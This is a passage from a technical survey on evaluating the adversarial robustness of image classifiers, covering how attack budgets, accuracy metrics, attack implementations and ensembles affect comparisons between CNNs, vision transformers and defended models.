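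Changing the dataset may change the ranking more than changing ε does. Under FGSM, architectures that did well on one of the three datasets tended to do well on the others. Under the stronger attacks, the correlation between datasets was close to zero or even negative. The floor could again explain much of this, but these results give little reason to expect the most robust architecture on CIFAR-10 to be the most robust on CIFAR-100.

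Among 408 networks with exactly two large convolutions in each block, and hence the same number of parameters, accuracy averaged over all attacks and budgets ranges from 21% to 40%. Averaging avoids having to pick one ε, but the small budgets, where accuracy is still high, contribute most of the total.

### Eighteen ImageNet models

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 well-known ImageNet classifiers without setting a common ε. The classifiers came from seven families and ranged from AlexNet of 2012 to NASNet of 2017. Each was attacked on 1,000 random validation images, excluding those it already misclassified. For each model, the researchers searched for the smallest attack size that pushed an image into a randomly chosen wrong class. The attacks succeeded almost every time, so the models could be ranked by the attack size needed but not by success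 rate.

Su and colleagues found that architecture mattered more for robustness than size. Networks of the same family had similar robustness whatever their depth, though greater depth slightly improved ℓ∞ robustness within three of the families. AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, was the most robust, while a MobileNet with about 1.5 million was among the most vulnerable.

They also fitted a formula for the ℓ∞ distance on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

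distance = 0.029 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062,

where accuracy is measured on clean images and ln is the natural logarithm. For AlexNet, with 56.9% accuracy, the formula gives 0.038, or about 9.6/255. For NASNet, with 82.7%, it gives 0.011, or about 2.8/255. NASNet therefore leads by 26 points without an attack, but AlexNet withstands perturbations more than three times as large. Their curves almost certainly cross.

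This trade-off held for the best models of the time but not for every pair of models, so the formula overstates how general it is. Su and colleagues fitted the formula to six models on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model is both more accurate and more robust. Among such models, a more accurate one is less robust by definition. The small MobileNet, for example, has 59.1% accuracy, far less than NASNet, but is still among the most vulnerable. Su and colleagues got consistent results on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly.

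The distances are also much larger than those at which ordinary networks usually fail. In Brendel and colleagues' comparison of attacks, a budget of 0.15/255 was enough to halve the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50. Su and colleagues' attacks had to make the network predict one particular wrong class, which probably explains most of the difference. The ranking may hold for ordinary attacks, but these distances are too large to use as budgets for them.

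Su and colleagues' ℓ2 ranking needs more caution because they divided each ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels to account for the models' different image sizes. ℓ2 distances grow only with the square root of that number, so this overcorrects and makes models with large inputs look more fragile than they are. The ℓ∞ distances need no such correction.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

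A convolutional network passes small filters across an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention to let each patch draw on information from all the others. Early comparisons found transformers more robust. Bai and colleagues objected that these comparisons were unfair because the transformer had about 86 million parameters while the ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had about 25 million, and the two had been trained on different data, for different lengths of time, and with different augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

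Bai and colleagues therefore compared the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, after training each for 100 epochs on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 76.9% for the ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack with the ℓ∞ norm on 50,000 images.

| Training | ε | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.001 | 17.8 | 22.1 |
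| Normal | 4/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, ResNet-50 with ReLU | 4/255 | 26.41 | 35.50 |
| Adversarial, ResNet-50 with GELU | 4/255 | 35.51 | 35.50 |

With normal training, the transformer is 4.3 points ahead at the tiny budget, but both networks get the lowest possible score at the customary one. A researcher could have reported either that transformers are more robust or that there is no difference, depending only on ε.

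After adversarial training at 4/255, the transformer led the ResNet-50 by nine points. Bai and colleagues then changed the ResNet-50's activation function, which transforms the output of each artificial neuron. They replaced ReLU, which has a sharp kink at zero and is used in most convolutional networks, with GELU, the smoother function used in transformers. This reduced the gap to 0.01 points, or five images out of 50,000.

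The training recipe mattered about as much as the activation function. With the transformer's usual strong augmentation, adversarial training of DeiT-S collapsed, leaving about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the convolutional network's recipe, training was stable, but accuracy under 100-step PGD was 31.9%, compared with 40.32% with gradually increased augmentation. This 8.4-point difference is close to the 8.0 points by which GELU changed the ResNet-50's accuracy under the same attack.

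The two robustness curves could still differ despite the tie at 4/255, since models P and Q tie at 3/255 and differ at every other budget in their table. But the clean accuracies here are also close, at 67.38% for the ResNet-50 with GELU and 66.50% for DeiT-S, so a large gap between 0 and 4/255 is unlikely. Only a test at larger budgets could show whether one model loses accuracy faster. Although swapping the activation function arguably changes the architecture, the result suggests that self-attention was not the source of the transformer's advantage at this budget.

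Bai and colleagues got a similar result with an attack that pastes patches of optimised texture over up to 10% of the image. With four patches, DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 47.7% to 19.7%. Training the ResNet-50 with two of the transformer's augmentation methods raised its score to 52.4% and reversed the order. The ResNet-50 still led, by 5.6 points, when the attack was strengthened to ten patches.

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* and a 2022 study by Pinto, Torr and Dokania both found transformers no more robust to attacks, and both blamed unfair settings for earlier claims that they were. *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes the 2022 study. Both studies did find transformers better on images that differ naturally from the training data, such as drawings or corrupted photographs. The survey adds that most comparisons used attacks designed for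 convolutional networks, which may be too weak against transformers. The DINOv2 transformer shows the risk of relying on a weak attack, because it kept some accuracy under PGD but none under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks.

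## How to compare models with different clean accuracy or numbers of classes

Bai and colleagues could compare a convolutional network with a transformer at a single budget partly because the two had almost the same clean accuracy. Models in comparisons of defences are rarely so closely matched. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best normally trained model and reports that the robust models' clean accuracy is 12 points lower on average. A reader then has to work out how much of a gap under attack was already there before the attack. Datasets with different numbers of classes raise a similar problem, since 50% accuracy is no better than guessing with two classes but far better than guessing with a hundred.

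### Four measures of the damage

Let A₀ be a model's clean accuracy, A its robust accuracy at some budget, and c the chance level. Researchers describe the damage in four main ways:

- The absolute drop is A₀ − A, in percentage points.
- Relative accuracy is the ratio A ÷ A₀.
- Conditional accuracy looks only at the inputs that the model classifies correctly when clean, and gives the share it still classifies correctly under attack.
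- Chance-corrected accuracy is (A − c) ÷ (A₀ − c). It is 1 if the attack has no effect and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

The invented ten-class models P and Q give these values at 2/255.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 84% |
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Absolute drop | 14 points | 8 points |
| Relative accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Conditional accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
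| Chance-corrected accuracy | 0.83 | 0.89 |

P gives more correct answers under attack, but Q does better on all four measures of damage.

The four measures can also give conflicting results. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the clean accuracy of RobustBench models and their accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, both on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

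| Model | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Absolute drop | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 79.1 | 53.1 | 26.0 | 0.671 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 73.4 | 50.1 | 23.3 | 0.683 |
| XCiT-S12 | 74.5 | 43.1 | 31.4 | 0.579 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 70.5 | 40.0 | 30.5 | 0.567 |

Swin-B has higher robust accuracy than ConvNeXt-T but loses more percentage points and keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy. XCiT-S12 loses more points than the WideResNet but keeps a larger share. With only 1,000 images, these differences in drop and share are too small to rank the models. The absolute drop can be much more misleading when clean accuracy is low. A model that falls from 30% to 5% loses 25 points, one fewer than Swin-B, even though it loses five-sixths of its correct answers.

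Relative and conditional accuracy are the same for P and Q, as they usually are in tests of adversarial robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, for example, attack only the images that the model classifies correctly and count the others as errors. Robust accuracy is then clean accuracy times the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly, so dividing it by clean accuracy gives that share.

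The two measures differ when a perturbation also corrects some mistakes, as blur or random noise sometimes does. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts each image into one of five outcomes: the model is right both times, goes from right to wrong, goes from wrong to right, repeats the same wrong answer, or changes from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy falls by the share of images that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right, so corrected mistakes make the drop smaller than the share of images that become wrong.

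Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly. After blurring, it misclassifies 20 of those 80 but correctly classifies 6 of the 20 it originally got wrong. Accuracy falls by only 14 points, to 66%. Relative accuracy is 66/80 = 0.825, while conditional accuracy is 60/80 = 0.75.

### The normalised area

Kunhardt and colleagues extended relative accuracy to a whole range of budgets. They wanted to compare networks trained on MNIST, which reach about 99% clean accuracy, with networks trained on CIFAR-10, where their best architecture reached about 80%. The plain area under the accuracy curve would have given the MNIST networks a head start. They therefore divided it by the accuracy at the start of the range:

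R = [1 ÷ (f(ε₀) × (ε₁ − ε₀))] × ∫ f(ε) dε, with ε running from ε₀ to ε₁,

where f(ε) is the accuracy under an attack of size ε. If ε₀ = 0, R is the average relative accuracy over the range. It equals 1 if the attack never lowers accuracy and approaches 0 if the model gets almost everything wrong throughout.

Kunhardt and colleagues trained 20 networks on each dataset for each of three architectures: LeNet (a small early convolutional network), ResNet-50, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 7,500 units. Each MNIST network started from the same random weights as a CIFAR-10 network, which was possible because they had enlarged the digits to 32 × 32 pixels and copied them into three colour channels. They also used the same training settings on both datasets for each architecture.

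They attacked the networks at nine ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3 and estimated the area by joining the results with straight lines. The table gives the mean R after training.

| Architecture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.097 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.572 | 0.139 |
| Fully connected | 0.313 | 0.034 |

The MNIST networks score between four and nine times as high, and Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that they are inherently more robust.

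That left open whether the pictures or the task made the difference. To find out, they blended each CIFAR-10 photograph with an MNIST digit in equal parts, then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. The ResNet-50s scored 0.296 on digits and 0.084 on objects, and the fully connected networks scored 0.150 and 0.023, so the task matters even when the pictures match. The pictures matter too, because the digit networks did worse on blended images than on plain MNIST.

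Kunhardt and colleagues also trained networks on one dataset and then retrained them on the other. This raised or lowered the final R by at most 0.024, which is far smaller than the gap between the datasets.

### Limits of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 comparison

Some of the CIFAR-10 curves rebound towards chance, and this rebound can make up much of a low score. A network with 80% clean accuracy that fell to 10% immediately and stayed there would have an R of about 0.125, not far below the 0.139 of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s.

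The range also gives little weight to the budgets that most CIFAR-10 research uses. Since 8/255 is only about a tenth of 0.3, a network that lost no accuracy up to 8/255 and all of it immediately afterwards would score 0.105. The undefended ResNet-50s score higher than that, although such a network would be a remarkable success by the usual standard. The budgets tested also keep R from reaching zero. The smallest nonzero budget is 0.0125, or about 3.2/255, and a straight line from full accuracy at 0 to zero accuracy there already contributes 0.021. The fully connected networks that named objects in blended images scored 0.023, close to this minimum.

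The attack was also weak. Kunhardt and colleagues used the single-step FGSM because it took little compute and seemed strong enough in early tests. They acknowledge that this goes against the advice of Carlini and colleagues, and argue that they did not need a stronger attack because they were not proposing a defence. But R depends on the attack as well as the networks. A stronger attack would lower both columns of the table, though not necessarily in the same proportion, so the ratios of four to nine are specific to FGSM. Kunhardt and colleagues leave open how the results would change under PGD.

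Their normalisation also assumes that every model has the same chance level. This holds for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, but they point out that the comparison would mislead if one dataset had two classes and the other ten. Suppose a two-class model and a ten-class model both fall from 95% to 60% accuracy. Relative accuracy is 0.63 for both, but chance-corrected accuracy is 0.22 for the two-class model and 0.59 for the ten-class model, because 60% is only ten points above chance when there are two classes.

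For such cases Kunhardt and colleagues suggest d′ ("d prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell stimuli apart. It measures the difference between the evidence for a right alternative and for a wrong one, in units of the random variation in that evidence. The same accuracy gives a higher d′ when there are more alternatives. Under the standard assumptions, an observer who is right 75% of the time has a d′ of about 0.95 when choosing between two alternatives and about 2.26 when choosing among ten.

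### Why P and Q swap places again

Between 0 and 4/255, P's average accuracy is 79.0% and Q's is 75.5%. Dividing by clean accuracy gives an R of 79.0/94 = 0.84 for P and 75.5/84 = 0.90 for Q, so the ranking reverses.

The average accuracy suits someone who must deploy a model without knowing the attacker's budget within this range. That person should pick P, since a correct answer under attack is equally useful whatever the model's clean accuracy. R measures the share of a model's clean performance that survives the attack. It is better for studying which training method or dataset produces more fragile networks, because it doesn't reward P for classifying clean images better.

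Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the plain area under the curve cannot fairly compare models with different clean accuracy, because it depends on where each curve starts. This is a good objection when comparing fragility, but a user comparing performance under attack wants clean accuracy to count, so dividing the area by it discards useful information.

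Normalising can also hide a crossing. The curves of P and Q cross at 3/255, but dividing each by its clean accuracy puts Q's curve above P's at every positive budget. The normalised curves alone therefore don't show that P is more accurate at budgets below 3/255.

Dividing by clean accuracy does not make the result independent of clean accuracy. *Robust Onion* (2026) tests object detectors on noisy images and finds a linear relationship between relative and absolute accuracy across detectors. The paper nevertheless describes relative accuracy as independent of absolute performance and therefore suitable for comparing models and datasets. The division adjusts for differences in clean accuracy, but accurate detectors may still respond to noise differently from inaccurate ones.

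### Models that guess

A model that guesses at random has the same accuracy on clean and perturbed images, so its relative accuracy, the ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy, is 1. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020) use this ratio as their score in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*. They point out this problem and compare the scores of two networks only after checking that the networks' clean accuracies are comparable.

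This rules out the absurd cases, but they don't say how close the clean accuracies must be. One of their tables compares a standard ResNet-50 with 73.3% clean accuracy to an adversarially trained one with 69.4%. Taken strictly, it would also exclude the comparisons for which people most want a ratio, such as MNIST against CIFAR-10.

Conditional accuracy penalizes random guessing but not constant answers. If a ten-class model makes a fresh random guess every time it sees an image, it is right on 10% of the clean images and 10% of the perturbed ones, but on only 1% both times, so its conditional accuracy is 0.1. A model that answers "cat" to everything gets a perfect score because its answer never changes. Chance-corrected accuracy is undefined for both models because its numerator and denominator are zero, which is sensible since neither has learned anything.

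### Why accuracy can fall below chance

Subtracting the chance level from accuracy assumes that a model can do no worse than guess. This is reasonable for blur or random noise, which destroy information regardless of the right answer. An untargeted adversarial attack uses the right answer to find a change that makes the model give any other. A strong enough attack therefore reduces a two-class model's accuracy to 0%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

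An attack can push a model's accuracy below chance. Durgule's normally trained network, for example, classified none of the clothing images correctly under attack, although guessing would have got about 1,000 right. This can also happen with more classes, where chance is lower. In Laugros and colleagues' experiments with 100 ImageNet classes, the standard ResNet-50 had a relative accuracy of 0.00 under PGD at 0.04 (about 10/255). Allowing for rounding, it classified fewer than 37 of the 10,000 test images correctly, while guessing would have got about 100 right.

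An attack with no limit on perturbation size can reduce any classifier's accuracy to zero, unless the classifier always gives the same answer. If measured accuracy instead levels off near 10%, as it does for some of the CIFAR-10 networks of Kunhardt and colleagues, the one-step attack has probably overshot.

Correcting for chance under a strong attack can reverse a comparison. Shirian and colleagues attacked one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on CIFAR-100, using APGD with an ℓ1 budget of 4. Each dataset has 10,000 test images. The attack succeeded on 96.04% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.48% of the CIFAR-100 images that the networks had classified correctly.

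| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly when clean | 9,497 | 7,592 |
| Images still classified correctly under attack | 376 | 191 |
| Relative accuracy | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Chance level | 10% | 1% |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | −0.073 | 0.012 |

The CIFAR-10 network keeps more correct answers than the CIFAR-100 network, and a larger share of them, yet the correction for chance gives it a lower score, and a negative one. Both networks have accuracies close to the true floor of zero, but the correction sets the floor at 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100. Relative accuracy is the better choice here. The measure d′ has the same problem more severely, since it is negative for any accuracy below chance and minus infinity at zero accuracy.

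Even a ratio with a minimum of zero doesn't make datasets with different numbers of classes equivalent. A hundred classes usually give the attacker more wrong answers to aim for, and some of them may look much like the right one. If a CIFAR-100 model keeps a smaller share of its accuracy, the cause may be the finer distinctions between classes rather than a worse architecture or training method. None of the four measures can separate these explanations.

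### Which images to attack

Studies from 2026 often handle differences in clean accuracy by attacking only images the model classifies correctly. Shirian and colleagues fix one such set for each pair of model and dataset and use it for every attack and budget. *MissClick* (2026) does the same for models that read a screenshot and choose where to click, since its two target models succeed on different tasks. Durgule used 3,000 correctly classified images per model to study the path PGD takes, because images the model already got wrong could distort the statistics.

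Sharing a set of images in this way makes comparisons between attacks on one model fair. Comparisons between models are harder because each model has its own set of correctly classified images. Of the same 1,000 ImageNet images, Shirian and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 766 correctly and their ViT-B/16 classified 800 correctly. The two sets therefore share between 566 and 766 images, so between 34 and 234 of the ViT's images were missing from the ResNet's test.

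When robustness is measured only on the images each model classifies correctly without an attack, the more accurate model may be tested on harder images. It can then look worse than a model it matches or outperforms on every image. Suppose two ten-class models, A and B, behave identically on 800 of 1,000 images, classifying all of them correctly when clean and 600 of them correctly under attack. B misclassifies the other 200. A classifies 150 of those correctly when clean and 30 correctly under attack. A therefore stays correct under attack on 630 of its 950 images (66%), while B does so on 600 of its 800 (75%).

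| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 63% | 60% |
| Absolute drop | 32 points | 20 points |
| Relative and conditional accuracy | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | 0.62 | 0.71 |

A is at least as good as B on every image, with or without the attack, but B scores better on all four measures of damage. Most of the extra images that A classifies correctly are fragile, and they don't add to B's damage because B gets them wrong even without the attack.

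Attacking only the images that both models classify correctly removes this effect. A and B then tie at 75% on those 800 images. Su and colleagues checked their ranking of 18 ImageNet models on such a set. However, the least accurate models determine which images remain, and those are probably the easier ones. In a large pool of models, a single poor one can remove most of the test set. The tie also leaves out the 30 additional images that A classifies correctly under attack, which count only in robust accuracy on the full test set.

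## Whether equal budgets mean equally strong attacks

Every measure of damage in the last section is calculated from the number of images a model still classifies correctly under attack. That number depends on both the model and how well the attack searches within its budget. If the search works well against one model but poorly against another, the second will look more robust than it is, even though both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

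### Steps, step size and restarts

PGD with K steps of size α can move a pixel value by at most K × α from its starting point. Suppose a researcher uses ten steps of 1/255 and starts from the clean image. At a budget of 8/255, the attack can reach the edge of the budget in eight steps. At 16/255, no pixel value can move by more than 10/255, so the attack is no stronger than one with a budget of 10/255. By linear interpolation, accuracy at 10/255 is 23.5% for the invented model P and 38% for Q, so the researcher would report at least these figures at 16/255, where the true values are 4% and 14%.

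The step size should therefore grow with ε. If each step is a quarter of ε, ten steps can cover 2.5 times ε, whatever its size. Scionis and colleagues' minimum-norm version of APGD changes ε during the run and scales the step size in proportion. An attack can instead keep its step size and take more steps. According to Carlini and colleagues, the number of steps an attack needs is roughly proportional to the distortion allowed and inversely proportional to the step size.

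Steps can also be too large. In an ℓ∞ attack, once the step size α reaches 2ε, every step pushes each pixel value to one end of its allowed range, so the attack never reaches the values in between. This happens when a researcher chooses a step size of 4/255 for a budget of 8/255 and reuses it for a budget of 2/255.

Carlini and colleagues report that gradient attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of 1/255, but they cite a case that needed a million. They suggest doubling the steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low step limit is a convenience for the researcher, not part of the threat model.

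Starting from a random point near the image can also reduce the distortion needed by about 10%. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier work in which at least ten starting points were effective. But when total computation is fixed, each extra start leaves fewer steps for the others.

### Loss functions and misleading gradients

Attacks like PGD follow the gradient of a loss function, and the usual loss can stop giving a useful gradient. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by 1,000 leaves its answers unchanged, but the probability it gives to the top class rounds to 1 on nearly every image, and the gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow at any ε. The second attack in AutoAttack uses a loss designed to withstand such rescaling. The scale of the scores also differs between ordinary networks, which is why Su and colleagues, comparing 18 ImageNet models, found that a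 fixed confidence setting for an attack isn't comparable across networks.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead an attack even though harmful perturbations exist. Designers sometimes cause it by accident, for example by using a layer that rounds its inputs or an activation function that flattens out. So the same attack at the same ε can be strong against one architecture and weak against another.

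Carlini and colleagues recommend testing for gradient masking with attacks that don't use gradients, and with perturbations made for a similar, undefended model. An attack that uses gradients has more information, so it should do better on almost every image. If an attack without gradients often succeeds on images where the gradient-based attack fails, the gradients are probably misleading.

### Three checks that involve the budget

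Some attack failures become visible when a researcher varies ε. Carlini and colleagues describe three checks of this kind.

**Attack success should not fall as ε grows.** True robust accuracy never rises with the budget, so if measured success falls at a larger budget, the attack is missing perturbations it found at a smaller one, often because its steps overshoot. In the voting study, VGG-16 looked more accurate at 255/255 than at 64/255, so the attack must have missed such perturbations at 255/255.

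At high distortion, accuracy must fall at least to the level of guessing. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can erase the picture, so if a model still does better than guessing, that is evidence that the attack failed. The data also limits how robust a model can be. For MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so the median distortion needed to fool a model can't be above 9.

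**The plotted range must extend until the attack succeeds on every image.** If the plot ends earlier, readers can't tell whether the remaining images are robust or the attack has stalled. If success levels off below 100%, the attack is flawed, perhaps because its steps are too small or too few to use the extra budget.

An attack can pass a check and still be weak. In the benchmark of Kaufmann and colleagues, PGD passes the first check against the larger DINOv2 model because the model's accuracy falls slightly as ε grows, yet AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks reduce its accuracy to zero. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient.

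### How AttackBench scores an attack

The true breaking points are unknown, so *AttackBench* judges each attack against the best result that any tested attack achieves on each image. It tests 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks.

Each attack may make at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the network. An ordinary gradient step uses one of each, so the limit allows 1,000 such steps. A wrapper around the network counts the queries and keeps the smallest successful perturbation, since some implementations return only the last perturbation they tried.

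Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD also need a search over ε. Under ℓ∞, the search starts at 1/255 and doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has one budget that succeeds and one that fails, it bisects between them. The search uses ten runs, so each gets about 200 queries.

The score, called optimality, is

optimality of attack a = (ρ × ε₀ − area under a's curve) ÷ (ρ × ε₀ − area under the best curve).

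Here ρ is clean accuracy, and the best curve is the robustness curve built from the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. The areas are measured over budgets from 0 to ε₀, the smallest budget at which the best curve reaches zero. An attack scores 1 if it always finds the smallest known perturbation and 0 if it finds none within ε₀. Its global optimality is its average score over the networks.

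In the earlier test set of five images, the breaking points were 0, 1, 3, 5 and 12, so ρ = 0.8 and ε₀ = 12. Suppose these are the best known values and a weaker attack finds 0, 2, 3, 8 and 12. The area under the best curve is 21/5 = 4.2, and the area under the weaker attack's curve is 25/5 = 5. The weaker attack's optimality is (9.6 − 5) ÷ (9.6 − 4.2) = 85%. At ε = 4 both attacks fail to break two images, so a test at only that budget would rate them as equal.

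Because ε₀ is the largest of the best known breaking points, a single very resistant image can compress the scores toward 100%. If the last image broke at 120 instead of 12, the weaker attack would score 99% with the same errors on the other images. So differences of one or two points near the top of the scale may correspond to noticeable differences in robust accuracy.

The best ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 were APGD, which scored 97.5%, and a version of it that targets several wrong classes in turn, which scored 97.6%. PGD scored 93.2% and the single-step FGSM scored 62.9%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so even the best one misses smaller perturbations that others find.

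### One attack in two libraries

Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD had a global optimality of 90.9% with its original code and 26% with the version in ART, a widely used software library. The main difference the researchers found was that ART by default starts the attack from five random points, while the original code starts from one. Under the query limit, the extra starts use up queries on budgets the search has already tried, so the search ends before it reaches smaller ones.

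The low score comes from using a default on a task it doesn't suit, which is easy to do by accident. It doesn't show that ART's version is weak in general, since with a fixed ε and no limit on queries, five starts should do at least as well as one.

The check for full success would barely have revealed the difference. With no limit on the perturbation, the original code fooled the networks on 100% of images and ART's version on 98.8%, but ART's perturbations were much larger than necessary. The check works better for a different attack in the Foolbox library, the boundary-walking attack of Brendel and colleagues. Even with no limit, it succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞, so something had clearly gone wrong.

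An attack's original code isn't always the better choice. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD scored 39.1% in its original version and 97% in another library, AdvLib. The original version used the usual cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib defaulted to the loss based on a ratio of score gaps. This probably explains much of the difference, although *AttackBench* doesn't include a test that changes only the loss.

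Cinà and colleagues therefore advise researchers to inspect an attack's implementation before relying on it. Two papers that both report "APGD, ℓ1, ε = 12" may have used attacks of very different strength because their implementations differ.

### The same attack against different models

An attack that is too weak by the same amount against every model would have a limited effect on their ranking. Judging by the scores for individual networks, however, the weakness appears to vary. The table gives the optimality, in per cent, of four attack implementations against three of the CIFAR-10 networks: one with no defence, one with a provable defence, and one with a defence that hides gradients.

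| Norm and attack | No defence | Provable defence | Hidden gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, APGD (original code) | 99.0 | 97.8 | 93.2 |
| ℓ∞, BIM (Foolbox) | 98.4 | 95.1 | 83.5 |
| ℓ1, PDPGD (AdvLib) | 95.6 | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| ℓ1, FMN (AdvLib) | 96.7 | 75.0 | 91.0 |

BIM, a close relative of PGD, is almost as good as APGD against the undefended network but ten points worse against the one with hidden gradients. Under ℓ1, FMN is slightly better than PDPGD, another minimum-norm attack, on the undefended network but 16 points worse on the provably defended one. Someone who chose between them by testing on an undefended network would have picked FMN and overestimated the robustness of the provable defence. Each network has its own ε₀, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but comparisons within a column are unaffected.

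One response is to tune the attack separately for each model. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) splits FMN into interchangeable parts so that a user can change its loss, its optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and the schedule for shrinking its steps. For each combination, Bayesian optimisation tries settings on a set of images, fits a statistical model of how the settings affect the median perturbation size, and uses that model to choose the next settings to try. The full attack then uses the combination with the smallest median.

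Mura and colleagues point out that the best settings can differ between models, so the search has to start again for each new one. They re-evaluated 12 robust models and found smaller perturbations than competing attacks did. Tuning applies the same procedure, rather than the same settings, to every model, which seems fairer. But it minimises the median perturbation size, so the chosen settings may not be best for measuring accuracy at small budgets, where attacks succeed only on the most fragile images.

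### Ensembles with a set number of queries

Another response is to run several attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image, as Scionis and colleagues do with their ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. They built the ensembles on 17 defended models, starting with no queries and repeatedly giving more to whichever attack raised the average optimality most per added query. They then tested the ensembles on 13 other models.

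The table shows the number of test models, out of 13, on which an ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, the attack that sets the scores on RobustBench. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 12 under ℓ1, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 8/255 under ℓ∞. For ImageNet they are 40 under ℓ1, 3.0 under ℓ2 and 4/255 under ℓ∞.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Customary budget, 4,000 queries | Customary budget, 12,000 queries |
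|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

The ensembles do well on whole curves, which Scionis and colleagues optimised them for. At the customary ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack is usually still slightly stronger.

Tripling the queries raised the average optimality on the 13 models modestly, from 97.83% to 98.94% under ℓ1, from 98.83% to 99.56% under ℓ2 and from 99.29% to 99.57% under ℓ∞. Scionis and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ gains least because researchers have studied it most, so attacks are already close to their limit. The smallest ensemble is usually enough for ranking, since the Defense Optimality Index ranked the defences identically at all three sizes in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset. The larger ensembles matter more when two models are close or when the value itself will be quoted.

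AutoAttack uses far more queries on robust models than on fragile ones. This is sensible because robust models take more effort to attack, but a fixed limit on queries per image would cut off the evaluation of the most robust models first and overstate their robustness.

The results at the customary ℓ2 budgets also suggest that AutoAttack's strength depends on how a model was trained. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 attacks, accuracy was never lower under the largest ensemble than under AutoAttack. On the 11 trained against ℓ∞ attacks that had any accuracy left, accuracy was always lower under the ensemble, by 0.1 to 1.5 points. All ten ImageNet models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and the difference reached 4.8 points on I3. I3 scored 20.3% under AutoAttack, 16.8% under the smallest ensemble and 15.5% under the largest.

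Using only AutoAttack to compare ℓ2-trained and ℓ∞-trained models at ε = 0.5 therefore slightly favours the ℓ∞-trained models. For example, the ℓ∞-trained C4 scores 70.9% under AutoAttack and the ℓ2-trained C5 scores 70.3%. Under the stronger attack for each model, the scores are 70.1% and 70.3%. C4 loses its lead, but the change is eight images out of 1,000, too few to say which model is better.

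### No attack is best everywhere

The networks in these benchmarks all classify photographs. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) asked whether the best attack stays the best when the data or the threat model changes. They split well-known attacks into six components, such as the loss function, the random start and the optimiser, and recombined them in every possible way to make 576 attacks, 568 of them new.

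They ran the attacks on seven datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, two sets of network traffic, one of phishing websites and one of malware. They ranked each attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the lowest curve that any combination of the attacks could produce. In some threat models, the attacker's budget included computing time as well as perturbation size.

No attack was best at every budget, and rankings under one norm usually didn't hold under another. Under ℓ∞, the attacks that did well on MNIST did almost equally well on Fashion-MNIST, and those that did well on one network traffic dataset did well on the other. The ranking on CIFAR-10 resembled none of the others. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

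Adversarial training changed the rankings too. Under ℓ2 on MNIST, with computing time ignored, the ten best attacks on the normally trained model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. An attack chosen for its strength against the first model would probably rank among the weaker ones against the second, so comparing the two models with it would exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training.

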